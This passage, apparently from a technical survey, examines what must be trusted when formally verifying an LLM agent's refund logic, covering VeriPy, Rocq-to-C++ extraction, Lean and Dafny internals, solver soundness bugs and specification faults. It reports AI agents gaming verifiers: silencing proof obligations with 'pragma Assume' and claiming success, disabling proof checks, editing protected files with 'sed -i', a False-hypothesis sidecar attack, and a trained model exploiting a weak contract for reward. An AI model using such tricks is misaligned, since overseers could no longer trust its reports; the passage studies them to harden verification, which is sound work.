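for every x: A_old(x) ⇒ (A_new(x) ∧ M_old(x) = M_new(x))

The new version must accept every input the old one accepted. Otherwise a programmer could get a proof just by adding a precondition that excludes the difficult inputs.

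A check like this would be useful for decision logic. If an agent rewrote `decide` to deny every refund, checking the contract alone wouldn't reveal the change, but comparing the new version with the old one would produce a counterexample, such as a refund of 6,000 that the old version approved.

In practice, the comparison is often inconclusive. Lwin tested pairs of versions from ten projects and proved four pairs compatible, two of which had changed code. The result was inconclusive even for a checksum function that hadn't changed, because VeriPy works from the contracts of the two versions, so identical code isn't enough for a proof.

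The proofs can also be long compared with the code. These figures give the lines of Python in five verified components, and the additional definitions and lemmas that each backend needed:

| Component | Python | Extra lines for Dafny | Extra lines for Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum for card and device numbers | 7 | 67 | 70 |
| Django's base-36 function | 11 | 27 | 106 |
| Time parser from Python's own library | 37 | 0 | 976 |
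| Validation of data splits in PyTorch | 94 | 357 | 1,759 |
| Line ranges in the formatter Black | 98 | 119 | 421 |

The components aren't a representative sample of Python code, because Lwin chose them and developed their proofs interactively. `decide` has no loops, and its proof would need far less work.

### A theorem with a false assumption

People or language models write VeriPy's helper lemmas in separate files called sidecars. In Dafny sidecars, VeriPy rejects assumptions and axioms, which LemmaScript's additions-only rule alone would allow. In Lean sidecars, it restricts the kinds of declaration and lists the axioms each theorem depends on.

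An audit found a way past an earlier version of these checks. In Lean, a file can declare a hypothesis once and have it apply to the theorems that follow. A sidecar could declare the hypothesis False, a statement that is never true. Anything follows from False, so every contract became easy to prove. For the refund function, the theorem would have been

False ⇒ (decide(state, amount) = Execute ⇒ 0 < amount)

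Lean's kernel correctly accepted a theorem of this kind, and its list of axioms looked normal because a hypothesis isn't an axiom. The mistake was in VeriPy, which reported the contract as proved without stating the hypothesis. VeriPy now rejects such declarations, and Lwin kept the attack as a test.

Lwin concludes that a report must match the exact statement requested, including its hypotheses. The checks on sidecars are part of VeriPy's trusted implementation, and Lwin states that they are not a verified security boundary. The translation also lacks a complete correctness proof.

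VeriPy can send the same Python function to both Dafny and Lean, and all 25 units in one group passed in both. This is good evidence against an error in one of the proof tools, but the two routes share the code that reads and accepts the Python. If both routes translated Python's `//` as plain division, the two proofs would be wrong about the program in the same way. Python rounds down, so 7 // −2 is −4, while Dafny and Lean both give −3 for 7 / −2. Lwin therefore also runs the Python code and the translated version on the same inputs, but notes that matching results don't prove the translation correct.

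Like LemmaScript, VeriPy can generate guards. They check exact types as well as preconditions, so a guard would reject the amount `true`. VeriPy generates a guard from the source and the contract even if the proof has not succeeded, so the presence of a guard is not evidence that anyone verified the function.

### Turning Rocq definitions into C++

For the opposite direction, Fang and Xiong (2026), in *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, had a language model build a whole program around a verified core. The program is an interpreter for the 47 basic instructions of RISC-V, a processor design. It has the same structure as the refund agent's `step`, with a function that takes the current state and one instruction and returns the next state.

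The work went through these stages without human help once Fang and Xiong had supplied the requirements:

1. A planning agent separated pure calculations from code with effects, and listed the types, functions and properties that the pure part needed.
2. A coding agent wrote the pure functions in Rocq, and a proving agent wrote the formal properties and their proofs.
3. Rocq checked everything. When a proof failed, the responsible agent received the error and the unfinished goal, and tried again.
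4. An extraction tool called Crane removed the proofs and turned the remaining definitions into C++.
5. Handwritten-style C++ code from the agent, the host layer, supplied input, output and other effects.

The JALR instruction jumps to a target address and saves the address of the next instruction so the program can return to it. It computes the target address by adding an offset to the number in a register and setting the last binary digit of the sum to 0. If the instruction is at address 400, the register holds 1,001 and the offset is 6, the sum is 1,007, so the processor jumps to 1,006 and saves 404.

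The plan turned this into three properties: the saved address is correct, the jump target is correct, and the target's last binary digit is always zero. A frame condition also requires memory and all other registers to stay the same.

With Claude Opus 4.7, the whole process took less than 30 minutes and produced 1,859 lines of Rocq, from which Crane generated 2,848 lines of C++. Fang and Xiong also tried the same task once with Dafny, and that run didn't finish in 30 minutes. They suggest that Rocq helped because it shows exactly what is left to prove, whereas Dafny's solver often just timed out. That explanation is plausible, but one run per tool on one project can't establish it, and they don't claim that Rocq is better in general.

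### What extraction assumes

The theorems are about Rocq definitions, but the computer runs the C++ that Crane generates from them. Fang and Xiong assume that this translation preserves the definitions' behaviour. An error in the translation would put a bug into the interpreter that no Rocq proof could reveal.

Integer size is also a problem in this direction. The Rocq code represents a machine word as an unbounded integer, but the extracted code stores it in a 64-bit integer, whose largest value is 2^63 − 1. The plan therefore keeps every word between 0 and 2^32 − 1. Intermediate results can be larger. A sum of two words easily fits in 64 bits. A left shift only just fits, because it moves a word by at most 31 places and so gives at most (2^32 − 1) × 2^31 = 2^63 − 2^31 before the program cuts the result back to 32 bits.

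A product of two words can reach (2^32 − 1)^2, which is almost 2^64 and doesn't fit. This interpreter avoids that overflow because the basic instructions don't include multiplication. But if someone added a multiplication instruction in the same style, the C++ program could overflow even though the Rocq proof was valid. As with the bound of 2^52 for refunds, someone has to show that every intermediate result stays within the range where the two kinds of number agree.

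Fang and Xiong tested the finished program, including the unverified host layer. A language model wrote 265 tests, an average of between five and six per instruction, and the program passed them all. A fuzzer, which automatically generates unusual inputs, ran the program on 98.2 million inputs in 12 hours without causing a crash or hang. The fuzzing result is useful evidence about the host layer, where bugs are likely to cause crashes, but weak evidence about extraction, where an error could produce a wrong sum without a crash. Running the Rocq definitions and the C++ code on the same inputs and comparing the results would test extraction more directly.

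### When a lemma-extraction pipeline must be trusted

"Lemma extraction" can mean deriving from annotated source code the statements that someone must prove, usually called proof obligations or verification conditions. It can also mean suggesting helper lemmas that make those statements easier to prove. An error in deriving the statements can make a false claim look proved, while an error in suggesting helper lemmas usually only wastes time.

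The tool that derives the obligations must not leave any out. For `decide`, there is one obligation for each of the three branches. Suppose a programmer forgets the test for negative amounts, and a faulty generator omits the obligation for the Execute branch. The prover receives two true statements, proves both, and reports success, although the function approves −3,000. No proof checker, however reliable, can detect the missing obligation, because it checks only proofs of the obligations that were generated. A generator that emits too weak an obligation can let the same error through.

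Helper lemmas are different because Dafny checks them, so a language model can propose them without adding to the trusted base. Suppose the model proposes the lemma that adding an amount to the total always increases the total. This is false for zero and negative amounts, so Dafny rejects it. If the model adds the condition 0 < amount, Dafny proves the lemma.

If someone instead tells Dafny to accept the false lemma as an axiom, Dafny can prove any contract, including one that the code violates. This is because the lemma gives 43,000 > 43,000 when the amount is zero, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

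Assumptions of this kind are sometimes hard to avoid. In Midspiral's study of xyflow, a library for drawing diagrams, the proof about one function uses `//@ assume` to describe what JavaScript's `find` does. That description is probably right, but it is part of the trusted base, so someone should check it by hand or by testing.

*Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a pipeline can use a language model's suggestions without trusting them. Frama-C, an established verification tool, derives proof obligations from C programs, and the paper's agent, LemmaNet, has to prove them in Rocq.

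One example is a Linux kernel function that converts hexadecimal text to bytes. Each pass of its loop reads two characters and moves the position in the text forward by two. The programmer wants to prove that the position never falls before the start of the text. This is obvious to a reader because the position only moves forward. But Frama-C's proof obligation also describes memory blocks, number ranges and the bit operations elsewhere in the loop, and it fills most of a page.

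LemmaNet goes about it as follows:

1. A language model reads the source code and writes the obligation in simple terms: if start ≤ position, then start ≤ position + 2.
2. This version is easy to prove, but nobody has shown that it describes C's memory correctly, so LemmaNet uses it only as a guide.
3. The model proposes two helper lemmas in Frama-C's own terms. By one of them, if p ≤ q, then both addresses lie in the same block of memory. By the other, if p and q lie in the same block, p ≤ q and k ≥ 0, then p ≤ q + k.
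4. Rocq checks the proofs of both lemmas.
5. LemmaNet uses the lemmas to prove Frama-C's original obligation, and Rocq checks that proof too.

LemmaNet uses Rocq's feedback to revise lemmas that turn out to be false or useless. Zhao and colleagues report that it outperformed two earlier proof agents, AutoRocq and Copra, by 26.8% to 51.7% on benchmarks that include Linux kernel modules and a parser for security certificates. These figures measure how well LemmaNet finds proofs. The soundness of a finished proof depends instead on Rocq and on the proof obligations Frama-C generates.

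LemmaScript and VeriPy do both jobs, so the trusted base includes their translators but not the helper lemmas that Dafny or Lean has checked.

*Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025) mathematically defines the meaning of a subset of Dafny and proves that a compiler and the tool that derives proof obligations are correct for it. The subset includes loops, arrays and methods that call each other, which is more than `decide` needs. For programs in this subset, users don't have to trust that the tool derives every necessary obligation. They still have to trust the definition of what Dafny programs mean and, if they run TypeScript, the translation from TypeScript to Dafny.

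## Proof checkers, solvers and compilers

When a tool reports that `decide` meets its contract, the user is relying on the software that produced the report, and that software can have bugs. Lean and Dafny verify code in different ways, so different components must be correct in each.

### From text to kernel in Lean

Here is a very small theorem about refunds:

```
theorem within_cap (amount cap : Int)
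    (h : 0 < amount ∧ amount ≤ cap) : amount ≤ cap := by
  omega
```

Lean processes it as follows:

1. The elaborator turns the text into Lean's internal language and fills in what the text leaves out, such as the fact that `≤` compares integers here.
2. It runs the tactic `omega`, which searches for a proof and returns a proof term, an expression in the same internal language. The shortest possible term is `h.2`, the second half of the assumption `h`. (`omega` produces a longer one.)
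3. The kernel computes the type of the term. In Lean, the type of a proof is the statement it proves, and the type of `h.2` is amount ≤ cap. This matches the theorem, so the kernel accepts it.

If a bug made `omega` return `h.1`, whose type is `0 < amount`, the kernel would reject the term. If the kernel is correct, a faulty tactic or an unreliable language model may fail to find a proof, but it can't get a false theorem accepted.

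The elaborator also translates the statement of the theorem, and the kernel receives only the translation. If an imported file has redefined `≤`, the kernel may check a different theorem from the one a reader sees on the page.

Lean's compiler turns `decideRefund` into a runnable program but plays no part in the proof. A compiler bug could therefore make the program behave differently from the Lean definition, even though the theorem would still be true.

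### From contract to solver in Dafny

Dafny's verifier first translates the program into Boogie, an intermediate language for verification. For the branch of `decide` that returns Execute, the translation amounts to this:

```
assume !(amount <= 0 || amount > cap);
assume !(spent + amount > limit);
assert 0 < amount && amount <= cap
    && spent + amount <= limit;
```

Boogie combines the assumptions with the negation of the assertion into a verification condition for the solver Z3:

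(0 < amount ≤ cap) ∧ (spent + amount ≤ limit) ∧ ¬(0 < amount ≤ cap ∧ spent + amount ≤ limit)

Z3 looks for values that make this true. There are none, so it answers "unsat" and Dafny accepts the branch.

If the programmer had forgotten the test for negative amounts, Z3 could have returned amount = −3,000, and anyone could confirm that counterexample by arithmetic. Philipp (2026) points out in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* that an "unsat" answer comes with no values to check. A false counterexample or a timeout wastes some of the programmer's time, but a false "unsat" makes Dafny accept a contract that the code violates.

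Translation errors that add an `assume` or omit an `assert` are more serious than the reverse, because they can make a false contract verify. A missing `assume` or an extra `assert` usually just makes a correct program fail verification.

| Part | Effect of an error |
|---|---|
| Lean's elaborator, on the statement | The kernel may check the wrong theorem |
| Lean's tactics | The kernel rejects the proof |
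| Lean's kernel | Lean may accept a false theorem |
| Translation to Boogie and to formulas | Dafny may accept a false contract or reject a true one |
| Z3 | A wrong "unsat" makes Dafny accept a false contract; other errors block a proof |
| Either compiler | The proof is valid, but the program may behave differently |

### Documented soundness bugs

A soundness bug lets a tool accept something false. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* cites earlier work that found such bugs in Dafny's verifier and compiler. Z3 has had dozens of recorded soundness bugs, many of them found with automatically generated test formulas.

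Philipp found more in 2026 by comparing solvers and proof checkers with independent tools. One formula describes a set B that lies within {0, 1, 2, 3}, contains 0, and has four elements when combined with itself. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} fits, but Z3 answered "unsat". A tool that relied on this answer would have reported a proof of something false. These are some of the faults and their status:

| Tool | Fault | Status by 21 November 2026 |
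|---|---|---|
| Z3 | False "unsat" for the set formula, and for some integer division problems under non-default options | Maintainers had closed all three reports of 18 November, two with a fix |
| clasp, a solver for rule-based programs | False "unsatisfiable" for a program with two solutions | Fixed |
| Bitwuzla 0.9.1, a solver for machine arithmetic | Confused two variables with the same name and gave a false "unsat" | Fixed in version 0.10.0 |
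| drat-trim, a checker for solver proofs | Read −010 as −8, because of the leading zero, and accepted a false proof | No reply |
| lrat-trim 0.2.0, another such checker | Accepted a false proof | The development version already rejected it |

A correct proof can also be about the wrong formula. The solver Sundance ignored commands that withdraw an assumption. When a script added the assumption x = 1, withdrew it, and then added x = 2, Sundance proved that x can't be both 1 and 2. That proof is valid, but Sundance should have checked only whether x can be 2.

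Philipp also lists three known bugs in the translation stage of Verus, in the version of 30 October 2026. Each can cause Verus to verify a proof function with a false postcondition in an ordinary Rust program. The translation produces the wrong query, which Z3 then answers correctly, so checking Z3's work would not expose the bug.

### Files that pass but prove less

A file can also pass because its author marked something to be accepted without proof. In Lean, the placeholder `sorry` stands for a missing proof and produces only a warning. An author can also declare any statement as an axiom. In Dafny, a method marked `{:extern}` can have a postcondition that nobody has proved, as with `ProposeRefund`. Verus has `assume`, which adds a fact without proof, and `external_body`, which makes the verifier trust a function's contract without checking its body.

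Compiled evaluation is harder to notice. Suppose a theorem states that the 100,000 refunds in an old log add up to less than some figure. Lean's kernel can do the sum, but slowly. The tactic `native_decide` instead compiles the calculation, runs it, and uses an axiom to accept the result, so a compiler bug could produce a false theorem. Philipp mentions a 2026 verification of Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt in which part of the checking relies on Lean's compiler in this way.

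Language models use these shortcuts when they get a reward or approval for passing. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), agents wrote cryptographic and network software in SPARK, a subset of Ada that the tool GNATprove can verify. When an agent couldn't prove some of its obligations, it silenced them with `pragma Assume` and reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and the agent's instructions then banned the practice. Later the agent excluded many pieces of code from proof with the setting `SPARK_Mode => Off`. A complete ban on that setting wouldn't work, because code that handles network connections legitimately needs it.

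### Auditing a Lean proof

In Lean, the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those used by its lemmas. An unfinished proof appears there as `sorryAx`. Three axioms are standard, and *Learn then Bet* (2026) states them in plain terms:

- `propext`: if two propositions imply each other, they are equal. For example, "amount > cap" and "not amount ≤ cap" are then the same proposition.
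- `Classical.choice`: if a type has at least one element, there is a function that picks one.
- `Quot.sound`: if a relation connects two values, they become equal once Lean groups related values together. If the relation ignores order, for instance, two lists of the same payments become the same collection.

*Pursuit of Truth and Beauty in Lean 4* (2026) notes that mathematicians once argued heatedly about the axiom of choice, but most now accept it because it is so useful. In Lean, the axiom also implies that every statement is either true or false.

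The Lean project behind *Binary Belief Propagation Fixed Points* (2026) includes an audit in its build, which fails if any declaration in the project's main namespace depends on an axiom other than these three. The audit covered 6,709 declarations, 5,452 of them theorems, but not every file in the repository.

A list of axioms doesn't show whether the theorem is the right one. The attack on VeriPy, for example, used a false hypothesis, which isn't an axiom and so wouldn't be listed. *Learn then Bet* therefore has two sets of files. The Challenge contains the definitions and the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and the Solution supplies the proof. A program called Comparator checks that the statement and definitions are the same in both. The shop could write the Challenge for its refund function and let an agent write the Solution, and the shop would then have to read only the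 Challenge.

### Assumptions in tiers

A proof about software that uses a language model often needs more than the standard axioms. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, gives every additional assumption a name and sorts all assumptions into four tiers:

| Tier | Example | What could replace the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's standard axioms | `propext` | Nothing; users accept them |
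| Mathematics not yet proved in the project | The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality | A proof in Lean |
| Cryptography | Nobody can find two files with the same fingerprint | A formal treatment of the fingerprint function |
| Judgments by models or people | A model correctly decides whether a text supports a claim | Nothing; only testing can support it |

This is finer than L3M's labels, which put all facts about the outside world into one group. The artifact has 46 audited declarations, 17 of which use no axioms. It has no unfinished proofs or compiled evaluation. Five assumptions belong to the last tier. Koomullil specifies what evidence a company should keep for them and, for some, how often it should repeat the tests. For the model that judges whether texts support claims, this means testing every month and whenever someone replaces the model.

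The wording of an assumption matters as much as its tier. A fingerprint has a fixed length, so there are more possible files than fingerprints, and some files must share one. An axiom stating that no two different files share a fingerprint would be false, and Lean could prove anything from it. The assumption has to be that nobody can find such a pair in practice, which is harder to formalize.

### Certificates for an agent's actions

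One group of declarations without axioms concerns an agent's actions. The certificate for each action contains the states before and after it, a precondition, a postcondition, proofs that both conditions hold, and a proof that the modelled action leads from the first state to the second. A trajectory certificate joins these action certificates into a run by requiring each action to start in the state where the previous one ended.

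For a refund of 6,000, the first state has 43,000 spent and the second has 49,000. A certificate for the next refund has to start at 49,000, which prevents reuse of the old total. If a precondition fails, the certificate doesn't type-check and the software blocks the action.

Koomullil points out that a proof without axioms may still use the wrong precondition. The states are also Lean values, so the certificate doesn't establish that they match the bank's records.

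In a small experiment, Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe actions into runs of an agent that managed files. Koomullil had originally planned to use planted instructions to make the agent take these actions, but the model, GPT-5, refused such instructions more than 95% of the time. The checker with preconditions blocked 12 of the 18 actions, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked five. Neither blocked any of six permitted actions that changed or deleted files.

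The experiment fell short of its 95% target. Five of the six missed actions were deletions in a task whose rules allowed up to five. The sixth was a move of a recently changed file, and the rule for moving files had no condition on age. The theorem held for all six because each action met its stated precondition.

### A harness around the Coq kernel

In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write proofs in Coq (Rocq). Their system, Aria, gives the agent a lemma and checks its proof. If the proof fails, Aria returns the error message and the unproved goal. The agent can revise its proof up to 30 times.

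The kernel's approval alone isn't enough for this. Coq accepts a file in which a lemma ends with `Admitted`, its counterpart to `sorry`, and it has no objection if the agent deletes a difficult lemma. Aria therefore runs several checks:

- Before each edit, it rejects text that adds `admit`, `Admitted` or a new axiom.
- It rejects new imports, so the agent can use only the modules already available.
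- After each attempt, Coq checks the whole file, with a limit of 300 seconds for each proof step.
- Another check confirms that every target lemma is still there and unchanged.

With these checks, the agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a Coq library for reasoning about concurrent programs, in about 380 hours of model time. Kan and colleagues had removed the original proofs from the files, but the model may have seen them in training. They respond that the new proofs differ from the old ones except in trivial cases. The agent also proved 72 lemmas in Lean that had no earlier Lean proofs.

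A check that searches for banned words is easier to evade than one that lists a theorem's axioms. In the example Kan and colleagues print, the ban covers the agent's editing tools, and a different rule screens shell commands. In his 2026 work on solvers, Philipp tested a similar arrangement and found that an agent could change a protected file from the shell with `sed -i`, a common text-replacement command. Coq can also list the axioms behind a theorem, and doing so at the end would catch anything the word search missed.

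### A second checker

All these audits rely on the kernel. A second, separately written kernel can check the same proof terms, so that a false proof could pass only if a bug affected both. Lean4Lean is such a checker for Lean, written in Lean itself. Koomullil cites it as external validation of Lean's standard axioms, but agreement between two kernels is evidence about their code, not the axioms, because both would accept the same false theorems if the axioms were contradictory.

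Two checkers can also share a mistake, particularly if one was based on the other or both use the same parser. Checking a theorem about `decide` with a second kernel still adds protection for little extra work, because the proof doesn't have to change.

### A verified route for part of Dafny

Another way to shrink the trusted base is to prove the tools themselves correct. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* does this for a subset of Dafny, using the proof assistant HOL4. The subset has integers, truth values, strings and arrays but no datatypes, so the refund function would have to take three separate numbers instead of a `State` and return its verdict as, say, a string.

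The compiler works in these steps:

1. An extended version of Dafny's existing front end writes the program out in a simple text format, and HOL4 reads it.
2. The compiler removes assertions and gives every variable a unique name.
3. It translates the program into CakeML, a functional language.
4. CakeML's own compiler, which already had a correctness proof, produces machine code.

The proof has to account for small differences between the languages. For example, this version of Dafny evaluates expressions from left to right, while CakeML evaluates them from right to left. CakeML also has no early `return`, so the compiler represents one as an exception.

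The verification condition generator is based on the same definition of Dafny. For two example programs, the developers proved the resulting conditions in HOL4, without Z3. One program swaps two elements of an array, and the other is a recursive function that returns 91 for every whole number up to 100. The compiler has also produced working machine code for 18 programs. Users still have to trust the definition of Dafny's meaning, HOL4, the front end in step 1 and the hardware.

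A verifier can also run inside Lean and produce ordinary proof terms for the kernel. Slides by Lean (2026) list three tools that generate proof obligations in Lean: Aeneas for Rust, Velvet, which resembles Dafny, and Lean's own `mvcgen`. According to the same slides, this approach has not scaled so far.

### Checking the solver's answers

Z3 is too large and changes too often for anyone to verify it easily. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* has the solver produce a certificate for each "unsat" answer, which a small verified program then checks.

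For a problem with two yes-or-no variables, the solver might have to show that these four conditions can't all hold:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The certificate adds "x" as a fifth condition and cites conditions 1 and 2. If x were false, condition 1 would make y true, and condition 2 would then fail. The last step derives a contradiction from conditions 5, 3 and 4. Condition 5 makes x true, condition 3 then makes y true, and condition 4 fails. The checker only follows the cited conditions in order, without searching.

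Arithmetic works similarly. To show that amount ≤ cap and amount ≥ cap + 1 can't both hold, the certificate gives a multiplier for each inequality, both 1 in this case. The checker adds the two inequalities and gets 0 ≥ 1.

Philipp's threat model assumes that any agent may be wrong or may cheat to get a passing verdict, for instance by weakening a specification, editing a test or falsely claiming success. Solvers may give false answers, and the translation from program to formula may be faulty. AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs. A human reviewed only the specifications, which the system then prevented the implementing agents from changing.

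For most kinds of certificate, the agents wrote two checkers, one in the proof assistant Isabelle and a much faster one in Rust with a proof in Verus. That proof depends on Z3, so on its own it would be circular. The system therefore also uses both checkers to certify Z3's answers about the checkers themselves. It also compares Z3's formulas with Verus's last intermediate language, but the earlier translation from Rust must still be trusted.

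The agents wrote about 45,000 lines of Isabelle and 87,000 lines of Rust for the checkers. This much smaller body of code remains trusted:

| Trusted part | Lines | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications in Isabelle | 2,546 | Human review |
| Their counterparts in Verus | 2,538 | Human review and comparison tests |
| Parsers and driver code | 7,308 | Mostly comparison or mutation tests |
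| Code that prints the verdict and handles files | 1,150 | Protection against changes |
| Tools that enforce the rules on agents | 1,357 | Simulated attacks |

The trusted base also includes Isabelle's kernel and code generator, the compilers, and Verus's front end and standard library. The enforcement tools run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed.

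The system certified all 3,726 of Z3's answers for 20 Rust packages, in about the time Verus needed. But three of the packages were the checkers and the other 17 were Philipp's own examples, so the result doesn't show how well the system would work on other people's code. To use it, a shop would also need its refund function in Rust.

### What review and testing found

The agents' own tests passed in every case in which a later check found a fault.

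Other agents reviewed the definition of Verus's intermediate language six times, and it failed four times. In the fourth round, a reviewer built a file containing an oddly written name that two parsers split differently. The program that validated the formula and the program that certified it therefore read it differently, and a false claim passed both.

**Differential testing.** The two checkers for yes-or-no problems gave the same verdict in 14,555 trials and rejected all of about 3,200 bad proofs. The trials also exposed six differences in how the parsers read files.

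**Mutation testing** introduces small errors on purpose to see whether the checks catch them. Verus rejected 396 of 492 altered programs. Many of the alterations that passed were harmless, for example because they only made a checker reject more proofs. But six alterations to the code that prints the verdict also passed. With one of them, the checker correctly rejected every bad proof and then printed "verified". Philipp extended the proof to cover the choice of verdict, and Verus then rejected all six.

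The agents' tests for the machine arithmetic parser did worse, missing 15 of 18 deliberate errors, including one that made the parser read "greater than" as "greater than or equal". In a refund rule, that error could let a wrong claim about an amount exactly at the limit pass as proved. The agents added 101 tests, which catch all 18 errors.

Simulated attacks on the whole process found six further gaps, none of them in the checkers' proofs. One attack hid an assumption in a file that the search for forbidden words didn't read. Another split a forbidden marker across two lines. A third changed the trusted printing code so that a setting outside the program could replace the verdict. Philipp closed these gaps, but repeating the same attacks doesn't show whether the fixes would stop new ones. All the agents came from one family of models, so reviewers may miss the same kinds of errors as the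 agents whose work they check.

### Down to machine code

A proof about source code applies to the running program only if the compiler preserves the program's meaning. If an optimizing compiler wrongly removed the test `amount <= 0`, the agent would accept negative refunds even though the source code had been proved to meet its contract.

GNATprove proved 49,280 obligations for the software in the SPARK study, but the machine code comes from GNAT and GCC, which nobody has verified. According to Philipp, the proof also assumes, without checking, that the code that reads random numbers from Linux and the code for network connections meet their contracts. The proofs also don't cover timing, through which a program can leak a secret key, so separate tools measured it.

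Tests of the finished program check the compiler as well as the source code, but only on the inputs tested. The study's program for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, passed every proof and completed its opening exchange with OpenSSH, a widely used implementation. The first encrypted message then failed because the agent had swapped two fields when computing the keys. No contract ruled out this source-code mistake, but the same test could also have exposed a compiler bug.

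A verified compiler such as CakeML's removes this gap, but the compiled program is sometimes slower. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, the Rust checker, which relies on Rust's ordinary compiler, ran about eight times as fast as cake_lpr, whose guarantee extends to machine code through CakeML. The difference would hardly matter for `decide`, which makes three comparisons.

One can also check the machine code directly, as the seL4 project does on some processors. Lean's slides describe Kraken, a model of common 64-bit PC processors written in Lean. With such a model, a theorem can be about the instructions in a program file, whatever compiler produced them. We then have to trust the processor model instead of the compiler. If the model gets an instruction wrong, the theorem may not hold on the actual chip. Kraken is meant for sequential programs, so it wouldn't cover two copies of the refund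 shell running at once.

None of this helps much when the verified code runs as Python, as in PocketFlow. The user has to trust Dafny's translation to Python, the Python interpreter, the compiler that built the interpreter, the operating system and the processor. A shop can still run its installed copy of `decide` on values next to each boundary, such as refunds of −1, 0, 1, 10,000 and 10,001 cents, and refunds that bring the total to 50,000 or 50,001 cents. The Dafny definition gives the correct verdict for each, so a different result from the installed copy would point to a fault somewhere between the proof and the machine.

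## Errors in the specification

Suppose two shops use the same `decide` function with the same contract, but one wants its limit of 50,000 cents to apply to each calendar day and the other to any 24-hour period. Dafny receives identical files, so it returns the same result for both, and at most one shop has the guarantee it wanted. A better proof checker wouldn't help, because the file doesn't record what its author meant. A tool can only compare the contract with something else in writing, such as altered versions of the code, expected answers for particular inputs, or an English description.

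### Four faults in a refund contract

A contract is too weak if it accepts programs that its author would reject. The safety contract for `decide` restricts only the verdict Execute, so a function that always returns Deny satisfies it, and no customer ever gets a refund. The shop can rule this out with a second postcondition:

```
ensures 0 < amount <= s.cap && s.spent + amount <= s.limit
  ==> v == Execute
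```

A vacuous contract constrains nothing, often because its condition can never be true. Suppose one programmer adds `requires 0 < amount`, and another, who records refunds as negative numbers, adds `requires amount < 0`. No amount meets both preconditions, so Dafny accepts any function body, even one that always returns Execute. The unverified shell can still call that function.

A contract copied from the implementation repeats the implementation's mistakes. Suppose the code lacks the test for amounts of zero or less, and someone writes the contract by reading the code:

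```
ensures v == Execute <==>
  amount <= s.cap && s.spent + amount <= s.limit
```

Dafny proves this, and the function approves a refund of −3,000.

The last fault is a property that nobody thought to specify. The agent might refund the same 6,000-cent order on Monday and again on Tuesday, with each refund within both limits. Even a contract that specified the verdict for every state and amount would allow this, because `decide` never receives the order number.

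### Writing properties without seeing the code

The pipeline that Moon and Varshney used for PocketFlow is designed to prevent copying when a language model writes the specification. It has seven phases:

1. A model reads the agent's code and maps its graph of steps, with the obligations for each connection.
2. It writes down the typed interface of the steps.
3. For each path through the graph, it generates the safety property, the abstract model, the relations and the proof.
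4. Three gates test the result.
5. Dafny checks the proof.
6. If Dafny rejects the proof, a model decides whether the cause is an open obligation, a missing annotation or a modelling error.
7. A model repairs the proof file, and only that file, and the work returns to the gates.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code, and Claude Opus 4.7 did the writing and reasoning.

The barrier is inside phase 3. The step that writes the safety property receives the interface and a general template for properties, but not the code. A later step sees the code while it builds the models, but it can't change the property. Moon and Varshney express this as

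MI(P; I | R, θ) = 0

Here P is the property, I the implementation, R the interface and template, and θ the model's weights. Mutual information (MI) measures how much we learn about one thing by knowing another. Once R and θ are fixed, we learn nothing more about the implementation by knowing the property.

This holds by construction, but it's weaker than it looks because R and θ can contain information about the code. Earlier phases derive the interface from the code. PocketFlow's source has also been public since 2024, so the model may have seen it in training.

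The three gates then look for specifications that verify too easily:

- Resolution: Dafny must parse and type-check the files within 30 seconds.
- Vacuity: the pipeline reduces the invariant to the bare requirement that the state is well formed, and empties the proofs of the lemmas. Dafny must reject this version. If it accepts, the specification demands almost nothing.
- Discrimination: a language model inserts a plausible mistake into the proof file, and Dafny must reject that too. For the refund agent, the mistake could be an abstraction that leaves the latest payment out of the total.

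Both alterations leave the main theorem and the trusted definitions unchanged.

### A rule about an empty list

Moon and Varshney's four runs covered both PocketFlow agents, with and without the barrier, and every path passed all three gates. For the agent that reads files, the template fitted well and removing the barrier changed little. Without it, the specification gained a clause about the history, a more specific starting point, and comments that cited lines of source code.

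The other agent looks up documents and may read only those on a list called `allowed_docs`. The template has no field for documents. Its closest fields are `tool_calls` and `allowed_tools`.

With the barrier, the model used these fields as stand-ins. Reading a document added an entry to `tool_calls`, and only permitted entries could be added. Despite its wording, the theorem is about documents, but it does rule something out.

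Without the barrier, the model recognized that documents aren't tools and left the record alone:

```
v'.tool_calls == v.tool_calls
```

The record starts empty and no step changes it, so it stays empty. The policy requires every recorded tool call to be on the allowlist, and an empty record satisfies this no matter which documents the agent reads.

The gates did not catch this because they test the part of the proof about the loop itself, such as step counts and history. The altered versions correctly failed there, but nothing tested the rule about tools separately. Moon and Varshney propose an additional check that each recorded list can become non-empty. A first step could be to have Dafny try to prove that `tool_calls` is always empty. In the faulty run that proof should succeed, which would expose the problem.

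One example shows that the gates can miss a vacuous rule. Four runs can't show how often this happens, or whether the barrier usually prevents it, because only one run combined a poorly fitting template with access to the code. None of the runs produced a specification that merely restated the code, which is the fault the barrier was built to prevent.

### Training against weak contracts

Tan reports on a model with 7 billion parameters that was trained to write Dafny programs for given contracts. Its reward was based on Dafny's response, which gave it a strong incentive to get programs past the verifier. During training, the average reward on held-out tasks rose from 2.2% to a peak of 58.1%, then ended at 53.9%. Programs that compiled but failed verification earned partial credit, so these figures aren't the share of programs that verified.

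Tan then inspected the answers to five held-out tasks that the training run had logged. In one task, about packing cowbells into boxes, the only postcondition was this:

```
ensures result >= 0
```

The model returned 0 and received the full reward. In another task, about the remaining area of a farm, the contract contained a helper function with the complete formula, and the model called that function.

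Outside training, the farm program would do a user no harm because it is correct, although the reward overstates the model's skill, whereas the cowbell program would be useless. Five tasks are too few to show how much of the rise came from answers like these, but the outputs also became shorter and more repetitive during training, which is consistent with such answers contributing to it.

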